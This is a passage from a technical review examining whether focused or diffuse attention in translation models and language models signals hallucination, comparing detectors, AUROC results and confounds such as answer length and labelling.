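Guerreiro and colleagues applied these detectors to 3,415 human-labeled German-to-English news translations from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022). The hallucinations arose naturally rather than from inserted tokens. Fully detached translations are unrelated to the source, strongly detached ones have little relation to it, and oscillatory ones repeat words or phrases. The table gives AUROCs.

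| Detector | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

All the AUROCs in the first row are above 0.5, so concentration was associated with hallucination. The first detector was very good at finding fully detached translations. At a threshold that caught 90% of them, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other translations. But to catch 90% of all hallucinations, it had to flag 72% of the sound translations.

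This evidence does not quite refute the claim for individual tokens, because the detector first averages attention over the whole translation. The constructed cases below have four output tokens and four source tokens.

| Attention of the four output tokens | Entropy for each output token | Distance of the average from even |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on a different source token each time | 0 | 0 |
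| All weight on the last source token every time | 0 | 0.75 |
| Even weight on all source tokens every time | 1.39 | 0 |

A perfect word-for-word translation (first row) and completely diffuse attention (third row) get the same distance, so a small distance does not show whether individual output tokens had focused attention. A large distance shows that the whole translation attended to the same few source tokens.

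Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, removed this ambiguity by measuring the distance separately for each output token and each of the six decoder layers. On the same translations, they compared 324 hallucinated translations with 2,882 correct ones. The average distance from even attention was 0.296 for hallucinated translations and 0.249 for correct ones. Attention also moved less from one output token to the next in hallucinated translations (0.082, compared with 0.124 in correct ones). In fully detached translations, the same source position tended to receive the most attention at every step. The paper's background section describes low concentration as the warning sign, but in its results the hallucinated translations had more concentrated attention.

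Their distance has a different weakness as a measure of spread, because it also depends on where in the sentence attention is concentrated. In a five-token sentence, evenly spread attention has to move an average of 2.0 positions to concentrate on the last token but only 1.2 to concentrate on the middle one, although the result is equally concentrated in both cases. Hallucinating decoders often attend to the end of the sentence, so part of the gap between 0.296 and 0.249 may reflect where attention falls. Both studies also average attention across heads before measuring it, so any disagreement between heads counts as spread.

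The pattern varied by layer and type of hallucination. For strongly detached translations and repetitions, the AUROC in the last layer was 0.46 and 0.37 respectively, so these hallucinations tended to have slightly less concentrated attention there. The measure was also a poor guide to faithfulness in news summaries. With a small summarisation model, it reached an average balanced accuracy of 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%, even though Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the cut-off using the test examples. They argue that a model can attend to the right source words and still misstate them, which no measure of concentration would reveal.

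Evidence from a method that does not use attention weights supports the intuition better. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) estimated how strongly each source token influenced each output token in a Romanian-to-English system. They used integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the input changes from an empty sentence to the real one. They expected a good translation to depend on a few source tokens, which would give the influence scores low entropy. The average entropy was 3.51 for correct translations and 3.91 for hallucinated ones, with standard deviations of about 0.5. If both sets of values were normally distributed, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71.

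The labels were approximate, because Tang and colleagues counted any translation with a human quality score below 25 out of 100 as hallucinated. The comparison also does not adjust for sentence length, and longer sentences tend to have higher entropy. But they also ran an experiment, training the system further with a penalty on the entropy of the influence scores. Compared with ordinary further training, the penalty raised BLEU from 10.7 to 24.5 on the sentences that had produced hallucinations and from 35.3 to 44.9 on those that had not, so the benefit was not specific to hallucination.

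The findings on attention and influence can both be true. A decoder might put most of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker even though that token contributes little, while the rest of the sentence has a weak, spread-out influence. This explanation remains untested because the two studies used different languages and labels. If it is right, the intuition that supported text goes with concentration would fit the evidence a model uses better than its attention weights.

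### Matching a query to a position

A more direct argument for the claim in language models comes from how an attention head computes its weights. If a head's query matches the key at one position far better than the keys at all the others, softmax gives that position most of the weight. A head that helps to copy a name from a passage could put a sharp peak on the name in this way, and there would be no peak if the passage contained no suitable name.

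Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, report a pattern in some heads that fits this argument. They treat tokens as points in a network, where the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. They then find the shortest set of links that joins every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. A response token with a weight of 0.9 on one prompt token can join through a link of length 0.1. If its weight is spread evenly over 100 tokens, any link through its own attention has length 0.99.

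In four heads of Mistral-7B and three of Llama-2-7B, the links were consistently longer for hallucinated responses across three datasets. Bazarova and colleagues associate copying with some of the heads their method selects. But the method selects heads that separate labelled examples well, so the result does not show how a typical head behaves. A strong link to another response token can also reduce the total length, even if neither token attends much to the source.

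The weaker half of the matching argument is the claim that attention has no peak when nothing matches the query. A head can have a default position, such as an attention sink, that scores moderately well whatever the query is. A better match outscores the default, but if there is none, the default receives most of the weight.

The made-up example below has 1,000 positions. In the first three rows, one default position scores 9. In every row, positions not mentioned score 0.

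| Case | Weight on the evidence | Largest single weight | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matching position, scoring 12 | 0.95 | 0.95, on the match | 0.27 |
| Five matching positions, each scoring 10 | 0.92 | 0.18, on each match | 1.84 |
| No match, with the default position | 0 | 0.89, on the default | 1.10 |
| No match and no default position | 0 | 0.001, on every position | 6.91 |

The matching argument holds for the first and last rows, where entropy rises from 0.27 to 6.91 nats. With a default position, entropy rises only to 1.10. A supported token that draws on five pieces of evidence then has more diffuse attention (1.84) than a token with no evidence (1.10). A test that always treats higher entropy as a sign of hallucination would rank those two cases in the wrong order, but the weight on the evidence would still separate them clearly.

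A head can also find a strong match for a wrong statement, as in the ultrasound example, and its entropy would then be as low as in the first row. The matching argument therefore gives a reason to expect concentrated attention to go with supported text only under narrow conditions. The head must match specific content, the evidence must be in one place, and when the evidence is missing, there must be neither a default position for the head to attend to nor a strong false match.

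### Attention that training has settled

Ostmeier and colleagues give a separate reason to expect wrong answers to go with diffuse attention, one that does not depend on matching. They suppose that a correct answer rests on associations that training has reinforced, and that further training would barely change the attention patterns behind those associations. If a pattern could still change a lot, the answer is less likely to be grounded in the training data. Testing this directly would mean searching the training data for every association an answer uses, so they looked for a measure they could compute from the model alone.

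They chose the trace of the softmax Jacobian, the table of how fast the weights change with the scores. This is the squared measure of spread described earlier. To derive it, let *Z* be the sum of all the exponentials, so that α*ⱼ* = e^(*sⱼ*) / *Z*. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j} Z - e^{s_j} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = \alpha_j - \alpha_j^2$$

Adding these rates over all positions, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1, gives

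$$\text{trace} = \sum_j \alpha_j - \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = 1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

The trace is also the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, none of which is negative, so it is a reasonable measure of the Jacobian's overall size. It is 0.06 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.75 for four equal weights. The same small changes in the scores can therefore change a diffuse pattern much more than a concentrated one.

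Ostmeier and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks whether a feverish child weighing 24 kg can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet. The model recommends half a tablet. The dose calculation is correct, but doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome. On their account, training has settled the attention heads that connect body weight with dose, but the attention that would bring in the warning remains diffuse. So even in this example, some of the attention behind the wrong answer is sharply focused.

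To test whether learning settles attention, they used five checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They gave each checkpoint 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers attached, and recorded the trace for each head and the probability the checkpoint assigned to each answer. For each of the four steps between checkpoints, they ranked the questions by the change in the correct answer's log probability, from largest increase to largest decrease. They treated the top tenth as learned, the bottom tenth as unlearned, and the middle 80% as the control group.

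The trace on learned examples fell relative to the control group at every step. The pooled difference was −0.0035, with a *p*-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹², so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The trace also fell further on examples that the model had learned more thoroughly. But the difference is tiny on a scale that runs from 0 to almost 1, and the small *p*-value doesn't show that the effect is large enough to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

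The unlearned examples had almost the same trace as the control group. Attention became slightly more concentrated when the model learned an answer, but it did not become noticeably more diffuse when the answer's probability fell most. A diffuse pattern is therefore not a clear sign that an association has weakened. Ostmeier and colleagues also found that the heads with the highest entropy in this model gave a trained detection probe the most information.

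They acknowledge a limit to the theory. The trace measures how far a pattern moves when its scores change by a given amount, but the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. If *gⱼ* is the rate at which the training error changes with weight α*ⱼ*, the gradient for score *sⱼ* is

$$\alpha_j \left( g_j - \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \right)$$

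When every *gⱼ* is the same, the expression in brackets is zero. So if a head spreads its attention over equally useful positions, training doesn't push it to change, however high its trace is. Its diffuse attention may be the pattern that training converged to.

The formula also shows that a concentrated pattern can be stable and wrong. Suppose the error would fall if a head attended more to the second of four positions, so that *g* is −1 there and 0 elsewhere. With equal weights, the gradient for the second score is −0.19. With 0.97 of the weight on the first position and 0.01 on each of the others, it is −0.0099, about 19 times smaller. The concentrated head needs a larger correction but has a smaller gradient. A low trace means that a pattern is hard to change, whether it reflects a mistake or a well-learned fact.

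Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to text supported by the training data, whereas the core claim is about text supported by a source given to the model. The two kinds of support can conflict. In the Olympics on Mars example, training has probably reinforced the association between Paris and the 2024 games many times. By Ostmeier and colleagues' reasoning, the attention behind "Paris" should therefore be settled and concentrated, even though the document does not support that answer.

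## What tests on text models found

A test of attention spread can refute the claim only if it always treats more diffuse attention as the sign of hallucination. A trained probe can learn a different direction for each head, so it can succeed even if half of a model's heads are more focused during hallucination. Suppose a model has two heads. The first has an entropy of 1 nat for supported text and 2 nats for hallucinated text, and the second has the reverse. Their average is 1.5 nats for both kinds of text, so a test that averages the heads would do no better than guessing. A probe that subtracts the second entropy from the first would get −1 for supported text and +1 for hallucinated text, which separates them perfectly.

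### Entropy with and without a supplied passage

The most favourable direction-fixed result comes from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, which covers three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and weights rounded to 4 bits. The models processed questions followed by a right or wrong answer taken from a dataset, rather than writing their own answers. Each dataset provided about 200 right and 200 wrong answers. The score was the attention entropy of the answer's last token, averaged over the heads of one layer, and a higher score counted as a sign of hallucination. The table gives the AUROC for the best of three layers (first, middle and last).

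| Dataset | Passage supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Yes | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| Simple facts | No | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |
| FEVER | No | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |

The simple facts are about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, and the right and wrong versions differ in one word. Only HaluEval-QA tests whether a source supports the text, while the others test whether the text is true. FEVER belongs with the others because the models saw its claims without the Wikipedia evidence.

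With 400 answers, a useless score would usually get an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56, so the TruthfulQA results are close to guessing. Choosing the best of three layers also makes all the results look slightly better than they are. But on HaluEval-QA, entropy worked well in all three models. This is the pattern the claim predicts, since a model can only focus on evidence if it has some. The paper likewise explains that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. But entropy does not record where attention falls, so it cannot confirm that those tokens were the relevant ones.

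### Other explanations for the HaluEval-QA result

The HaluEval-QA figures all come from the first layer, where each query and key depends on a single token because no earlier layer has combined information from different positions. The score a head gives a pair of positions therefore depends only on the two tokens and their positions. A first-layer head can detect that the last token of an answer also occurs in the passage, but it cannot detect that the answer as a whole contradicts the passage.

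Matching tokens could still produce a real difference. If the passage mentions "U.S. Highway 60", an answer ending in "60" has an identical token to attend to, while an answer ending in "70" may not. But a wrong answer that copied another number from the passage would also have a match. If this explanation is right, low entropy would show that the answer's last token appears in the source, which is a much weaker finding than that the source supports the answer.

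The wrong answers may also differ in style from the right ones, including in how they end, because ChatGPT wrote only the wrong ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of hallucination detectors, reports that hallucinated responses are consistently longer than sound ones, including in HaluEval, and that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. If the longer answers are more often full sentences, their last token is more often a full stop, whose attention may be diffuse regardless of the sentence's content.

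Answer length itself probably explains little of the result. If the passage and question have 150 tokens, the right answer has 4 and the wrong answer has 14, the maximum entropy for the last token is only 0.06 nats higher for the wrong answer. Differences in passage length would have a much larger effect, but they apply equally to right and wrong answers. The identity of the last token is a more serious concern.

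A probe trained on hidden states had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA in all three models, compared with 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. The near-perfect scores on HaluEval-QA could mean that the models represent support very clearly, or that the two sets of answers are easy to tell apart for some other reason.

A simple control would pair each answer with the passage from a different question. If low entropy reflects support, the entropy of the right answers should rise sharply and that of the wrong ones should hardly change. If low entropy instead reflects how the answers end, the gap between right and wrong answers should remain. Comparing only answers with the same final token would also help.

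### Average entropy across all heads

Ostmeier and colleagues had five models write their own answers, which avoided the problem of supplied answers. Following their gradient argument, they averaged the squared measure of spread over all heads and treated a high average as a sign of a wrong answer. This method required no training. They labeled most answers by exact match against a reference answer, so their test measured correctness rather than support.

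The mean AUROC over all models and datasets was 0.736. In paired comparisons, the measure beat each of six other untrained scores in at least 17 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The results by dataset were:

| Dataset | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.879 |
| MedMCQA | Multiple-choice medical questions | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, no passage | 0.693 |
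| HotpotQA | Questions on supplied paragraphs | 0.668 |
| FEVER | Checking claims | 0.632 |

This is good evidence that attention spread can predict wrong answers when the direction of the relationship is chosen beforehand. It is weaker evidence for the core claim, which is about text written from a source. The measure did best on mathematics, where the prompt contains no passage to copy the answer from, and had an AUROC of only 0.668 on HotpotQA, where the prompt contains the evidence. This is almost the opposite of the previous experiment, where supplying a passage made entropy useful.

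The results also differed greatly between models:

| Model | Writes out its reasoning first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.800 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Yes | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.536 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average spread of attention was barely better than guessing at detecting hallucination. The uncertainty in the model's next-word probabilities, a standard score that does not use attention, had an AUROC of 0.723. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the weak attention result as an open question.

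The measure may partly detect long reasoning. Spread increases with the number of positions, and reasoning adds hundreds of them. In the earlier example of a head with one matching position that scores 5.69 above the rest, the squared measure rises from 0.44 over 100 positions to 0.95 over 1,000. If a model writes more when a question is hard, its wrong answers will tend to have more diffuse attention even if the matches are just as good.

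The experiment's length limit could strengthen this effect. Ostmeier and colleagues capped responses at 768 tokens and removed cut-off answers from the training data but not from the test data. A response cut off before its answer is both wrong and among the longest. The four reasoning models wrote about 470 tokens of reasoning on average on MedMCQA, compared with about 240 on TriviaQA, so more of their MedMCQA responses probably reached the limit. The AUROC was also higher on MedMCQA. Llama-3.1-8B wrote no reasoning, and its answers averaged only 9 tokens on TriviaQA and 11 on MedMCQA. Comparing only responses of similar length would show how much of the difference between models this explains.

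Training a probe changed the result for Llama-3.1-8B far more than for the other models. When Ostmeier and colleagues fitted a probe to the spread of attention in each of its heads, the AUROC was 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.739 on MedMCQA. The model's attention therefore carried a lot of information about correctness that the average across heads did not capture. Either some heads were more focused when the answer was wrong, or a few informative heads had little influence on an average over 1,024.

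Much of what a probe learns is specific to its dataset. Across models, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.87 on the dataset they were trained on but 0.74 on others, no better than the untrained average. Ostmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that what transfers is the general tendency for errors to be more likely when spread is higher. That interpretation fits the reasoning models better than it fits Llama-3.1-8B, for which this tendency had almost no predictive value.

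### Conflicting results for Llama and Qwen3

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* found nearly the reverse pattern in two of the same models. Attention was clearly more diffuse in hallucinated answers from Llama-3.1-8B and somewhat more diffuse in those from Mistral-7B, but attention entropy did not change noticeably in Qwen3-32B or Phi-4. Hallucinated answers from Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 instead had more self-attention (attention from a token to its own position), especially in the later layers. In most heads of Llama and Mistral, self-attention was lower in hallucinated answers, but this difference was less significant.

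The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Ostmeier and colleagues | *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, MedMCQA, FEVER, MATH | TruthfulQA, NQ-Open |
| Labels | Mostly exact match with a reference | GPT-4's judgement |
| Tokens | Averaged over a section of the text | A head's whole attention map |
| Measure | 1 minus the sum of squared weights | Joint Shannon entropy |
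| Result | AUROC of the average over heads | Differences between group means |

The difference in the last row may largely resolve the conflict over Llama. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* compared the two groups of answers head by head with the Mann–Whitney test, which tests whether values tend to be higher in one group than in the other. Its statistic is a rescaled AUROC. With many answers, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. NQ-Open has 3,610 questions that people typed into Google. If half the answers were hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.536 would be nearly four standard errors from chance, with a *p*-value of about 0.0002. Llama's attention could therefore be reliably more diffuse during hallucination and still be almost useless for detecting it.

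This does not explain Qwen3-32B, which had an AUROC of 0.800 in one study and no noticeable change in the other. The length limit on reasoning and the choice of datasets are possible reasons for the difference. Ostmeier and colleagues got their best results on medicine and mathematics, which *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* did not test.

The labels could also matter. Exact matching counts a right answer in the wrong form as an error. Llama's answers on HotpotQA averaged 48 tokens although the prompt asked for one to five words, so some of its "wrong" answers may have been correct but too long. GPT-4 can accept such answers, but it makes other mistakes. When the researchers checked its labels on 100 prompts, 92% were correct for Llama's responses and 87% for Qwen3-32B's. Noisier labels would make any real difference in Qwen3-32B harder to see, though probably not enough to hide one as large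 as 0.800 implies.

The entropy formula also behaves differently with length. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* divides all the weights in a head's attention map by their total and computes one entropy for the result. Each token's weights sum to 1, so the total for *n* tokens is *n*, and the joint entropy works out as

$$H_{\text{joint}} = \log n + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i$$

where *Hᵢ* is the ordinary attention entropy of token *i*. The second term is the average spread, but the first depends only on length. Doubling the text from 50 tokens to 100 adds 0.69 nats even if the average spread stays the same. The researchers describe their measures as independent of response length, but this is true only of the number of measures, not of their values.

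If Llama and Mistral wrote longer answers when they hallucinated, part of the extra entropy could come from the first term. Longer answers would have the same effect in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, so length could explain the difference between models only if those two did not also write longer answers when they hallucinated. Computing both measures on the same responses, at matched lengths, would distinguish between these explanations. Neither study shows that diffuse attention is a general sign of wrong answers in Llama or in Qwen3.

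### A score based on self-attention

Researchers often compare new detectors with the attention score that Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, proposed. The score needs no training and works on text from any model, because a second model can process the text and supply the attention weights. Sriramanan and colleagues derived it from the determinant of the attention map, a single number computed from the whole table of weights. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every weight on one side of the table's diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a table is just the product of its diagonal entries, which here are the weights that tokens give to their own positions. For *m* tokens and *h* heads, the score is the average logarithm of these weights:

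$$\text{attention score} = \frac{1}{h\,m}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \alpha^{(k)}_{tt}$$

This score measures how much attention tokens give themselves, not how widely they spread the rest. A token that gives itself 0.2 of its attention adds log 0.2 = −1.61 to the sum, whether the other 0.8 goes to one word of evidence or is scattered over a hundred irrelevant ones. A high or low score therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim. The score is still a useful baseline because it shows how well a simple attention measure can detect hallucination without identifying evidence.

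In the tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, the attention score had a mean AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.736 for average spread. It matched average spread on MATH (0.882 and 0.879) and was close to guessing on Llama-3.1-8B (0.501). *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reported similarly weak results for Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.49 to 0.67 on six question-answering datasets.

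Researchers also disagree about whether high or low values signal hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues flag a response when its score is high enough to reach a threshold. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite, on the grounds that strong self-attention shows that a model is building coherently on its previous inference. Both could be right for some models, because *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* found more self-attention during hallucination in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B but mostly less in Llama and Mistral.

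In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested what the attention score responds to. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short, template-based answers to questions on multiplication, the dates of historical events and counting words, changing one property at a time. For the largest numerical errors, the score's AUROC at the best layer for each subject was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting. When they mixed the three subjects, the best layer's AUROC fell to 0.60, because the subjects differed from one another more than right answers differed from wrong ones.

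The score had an AUROC of 0.83 for responses that stopped early and 0.08 for responses that repeated themselves with inconsistent answers. Length could explain both results. A token that attends evenly to *n* positions gives only 1/*n* of its attention to itself, so the score tends to fall as a text gets longer. Responses that stop early should therefore score higher than normal ones, and repeated responses should score lower because they are longer.

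Yeats and colleagues improved the score by comparing each answer with six versions in which they had slightly changed the number, keeping the subject, the wording and nearly all of the length constant. For small errors in the mixed set, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The method requires knowing which token is the answer and how to alter it, so it suits arithmetic better than prose. The result suggests that an attention measure can look useless when compared across different prompts even if it contains a clear signal within each one.

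### Trained probes on concentration

van Dijk fitted probes to the average divergence from uniform attention in each head, a number that rises as attention becomes more concentrated. The models wrote their own answers, and the labels recorded whether these were correct. The table gives the AUROCs. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
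|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The probes did not do best on HotpotQA, the only one of the four datasets that supplies passages. They had AUROCs of about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, where untrained last-token entropy had done little better than guessing. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since van Dijk's models chose a letter from a list of options and the sample was only 272 questions per run. Still, the gap shows how much a probe can gain by choosing and weighting individual heads.

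Van Dijk suggests that hallucination may come with attention concentrated on misleading tokens, or with nearly uniform attention when the model lacks reliable knowledge. Either result from the probe would have been consistent with this hypothesis. Divergence tended to be higher for incorrect answers, especially among the most extreme values, so wrong answers more often came with very concentrated attention. This is evidence against a general form of the claim that focused attention marks supported text, although the probe tested whether answers were correct rather than whether a source supported them.

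The information was spread over many heads. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.858 with all heads and rose to 0.872 after van Dijk removed the 50 heads that the probe had weighted most heavily. Removing the middle layers lowered it to 0.844. No head was selected on all four datasets, so a probe trained for one task may not suit another.

Concentration also depended on the type of word. Names had higher divergence than ordinary content words, while punctuation and common function words such as "the" had lower. On TriviaQA, names made up about 73% of the words in the most concentrated 1%. A token-by-token detector could therefore rate a false name as better supported than a correct "the". A fair test would compare supported names with unsupported names.

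### How answer length affects the probes

van Dijk checked whether simple properties of the text could predict correctness on TriviaQA, and concluded that they were close to chance or weakly related to it in reverse. The length of the generated answer had an AUROC of 0.36. Because correct answers were the positive class, this means that longer answers were more often wrong. A detector that flagged the longer answer of a pair would score 0.64. That is well below the probe, but it is not chance, and the direction agrees with *The Illusion of Progress*.

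Answer length affects this probe because divergence grows with the number of positions, *T*, even when entropy stays the same. The TriviaQA prompts contain no passage, so the answer makes up a large part of the text. If a question has 30 tokens and a head's entropy is always 1 nat, the average divergence over the answer is about 2.50 for a 5-token answer and 2.75 for a 25-token answer. If wrong answers tend to be longer, they will also tend to have higher divergence.

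The most extreme divergence values are especially sensitive to answer length. Divergence reaches its maximum, log *T*, when a head puts all its weight on one position, as heads with an attention sink nearly do. At the last token, that maximum would be 3.56 for the shorter answer and 4.01 for the longer one. The extreme divergence that van Dijk found in wrong answers may therefore partly reflect their length.

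Answer length cannot fully explain the probe's performance, though, because the probe still did much better than chance when it used only the question. On TruthfulQA, the models answered with a single letter, so answer length could hardly vary. Prompt length could still vary, however, and questions with more options are longer and harder to guess correctly.

A better check is to measure detection separately among texts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its examples into four equal groups by number of characters. Its main detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so it was not simply separating long texts from short ones. Among the longest tenth of texts, the AUROC was 0.865, but that estimate comes from only 31 examples. The same test would be easy to apply to attention entropy.

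### The opposite assumption

Ogasa and Arase also built a successful detector, but they expected hallucinated text to show biased attention, roughly the reverse of the claim. They used RAGTruth, so their experiment tested whether a source supports each token. This is closer to the core claim than a test of whole answers.

For each token and each head, they computed the average attention the token receives from later tokens, the spread of that attention, and the spread of the attention the token gives. A small transformer then classified the tokens using all these numbers. The table compares this classifier with a detector made by fine-tuning all of Llama-3-8B. The figures are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the share of hallucinated tokens found with the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated.

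| Task | Attention features | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Descriptions of businesses from data | 55.3 | 50.4 |
| News summaries | 42.7 | 41.6 |

The attention features did better on two of the three tasks, but spread contributed little. With only the average incoming attention, the F1 score was 54.2 for business descriptions and 40.5 for summaries. Adding both measures of spread raised these scores by 1.1 and 2.2 points. The features also measure attention within the output text, not attention to the source. They could indicate that a word fits badly with the rest of the response, but not whether the model was focusing on evidence when it wrote the word.

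The detector also missed some kinds of hallucination much more often than others. In question answering, it found about 74% of tokens that added baseless information but only 4% of those that plainly contradicted the source. The fine-tuned model found only 8% of the contradictions, so they may have been hard to detect in that task. In business descriptions, the attention-based detector found 65% of plain contradictions and a smaller share of baseless information.

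This detector could succeed whether attention is more focused or more diffuse during hallucination. Its layers combine the features in complex ways, so no single coefficient shows which way a head tended. Van Dijk's probe has one coefficient per head, but the published list of selected heads omits the coefficients' signs. The same uncertainty applies to trained detectors that use other attention features, such as the attention sinks used by Binkowski and colleagues.

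Ostmeier and colleagues come closest to showing, for each head, whether focused or diffuse attention marks hallucination. For a probe on OLMo-2-1B, they computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each head pushes a prediction up or down, and found both positive and negative values. This suggests that the pattern may differ between heads, but it doesn't prove it, because a SHAP value depends on the head's entropy in the examples as well as on its coefficient.

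*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* provides indirect evidence that probes do not need a common direction. The researchers added the entropy of each head to probes that already used other features of the attention map. This raised the AUROC by 0.015 in Phi-4 and by 0.008 in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over two datasets and two sampling settings. The gains are small, but the larger one was in Phi-4, where hallucinated and sound answers had almost the same entropy in most heads.

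## Whether steady attention separates supported from unsupported text

The intuition also holds that attention is steady when a source supports the text, whether across neighbouring positions, successive generated tokens or heads.

A head that copies a name shows why each kind of steadiness needs its own test. Suppose a passage mentions "Mother Love Bone" and the model repeats the name. For each word, the head puts nearly all its weight on the matching word in the passage, so the weights jump from almost 0 to almost 1 and back within three positions. The attention also moves forward one position with every word. The source fully supports the name, yet the attention is unsteady across both positions and tokens. If other heads in the layer track grammar instead, attention will also differ across heads.

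### A frequency measure of jagged attention

Qi and colleagues tested steadiness across neighbouring positions, using the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat and Mistral-7B. Their detector works in five steps:

1. The model processes a response together with its source, which gives a set of attention weights for each token and head.
2. The weights on the source form one signal and the weights on the response so far form another. Token position plays the role that time plays in a sound recording.
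3. A high-pass filter removes slow changes from each signal and keeps rapid ones.
4. The filtered values, squared, added up and reduced to a square root, give one energy score per signal.
5. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, combines the scores from all heads to predict whether the source supports the token.

For LLaMA-7B, the classifier receives 2,048 scores per token, two for each head.

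The researchers compared three filters. The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves. They kept only waves with frequencies above 0.45 cycles per token, close to the maximum of 0.5, at which a wave alternates between high and low at every token. The wavelet transform uses short waves that each cover a small stretch of text, which preserves where a change occurs. The Laplacian compares each weight with its two neighbours and needs no cut-off. *When Looking Is Not Enough* applies a similar operator to attention over image regions.

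### Results on RAGTruth and HalluRAG

The table gives AUROCs for single tokens, averaged over the three RAGTruth tasks and HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each row reports a trained probe, and the labels mark whether the source supports the text.

| Features | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier energy | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| Wavelet energy | 0.795 | 0.813 | 0.860 |
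| Laplacian energy | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.849 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| Entropy | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.830 |
| Variance | 0.603 | 0.690 | 0.683 |

Fourier energy's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than entropy's and at most 0.02 higher than that of Chuang and colleagues' lookback ratio. The largest gains were on news summaries, where Fourier energy scored 0.736 for LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.687 for entropy and 0.670 for the lookback ratio. For question answering with Mistral-7B, the lookback ratio was slightly ahead (0.915 against 0.910). When Qi and colleagues averaged the features over windows of eight tokens, Fourier energy's lead over entropy grew to 0.07–0.11.

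The smaller differences could be due to chance. Each RAGTruth task has only 150 test responses, and tokens from the same response are not independent. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth contain hallucination. At that rate, the question-answering test set would include about 77 such answers.

HalluRAG is also a coarser test than the token-level scores suggest. *CORTEX* (2026) points out that GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, so every word in a hallucinated sentence counts as hallucinated, even "the". A detector can therefore score well by recognising hallucinated sentences without locating the unsupported details in them.

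Qi and colleagues also compared frequency bands. High frequencies gave better results for all three models than low frequencies or the whole signal, which did about equally well. Performance varied little over a broad range of cut-offs but fell above 0.45.

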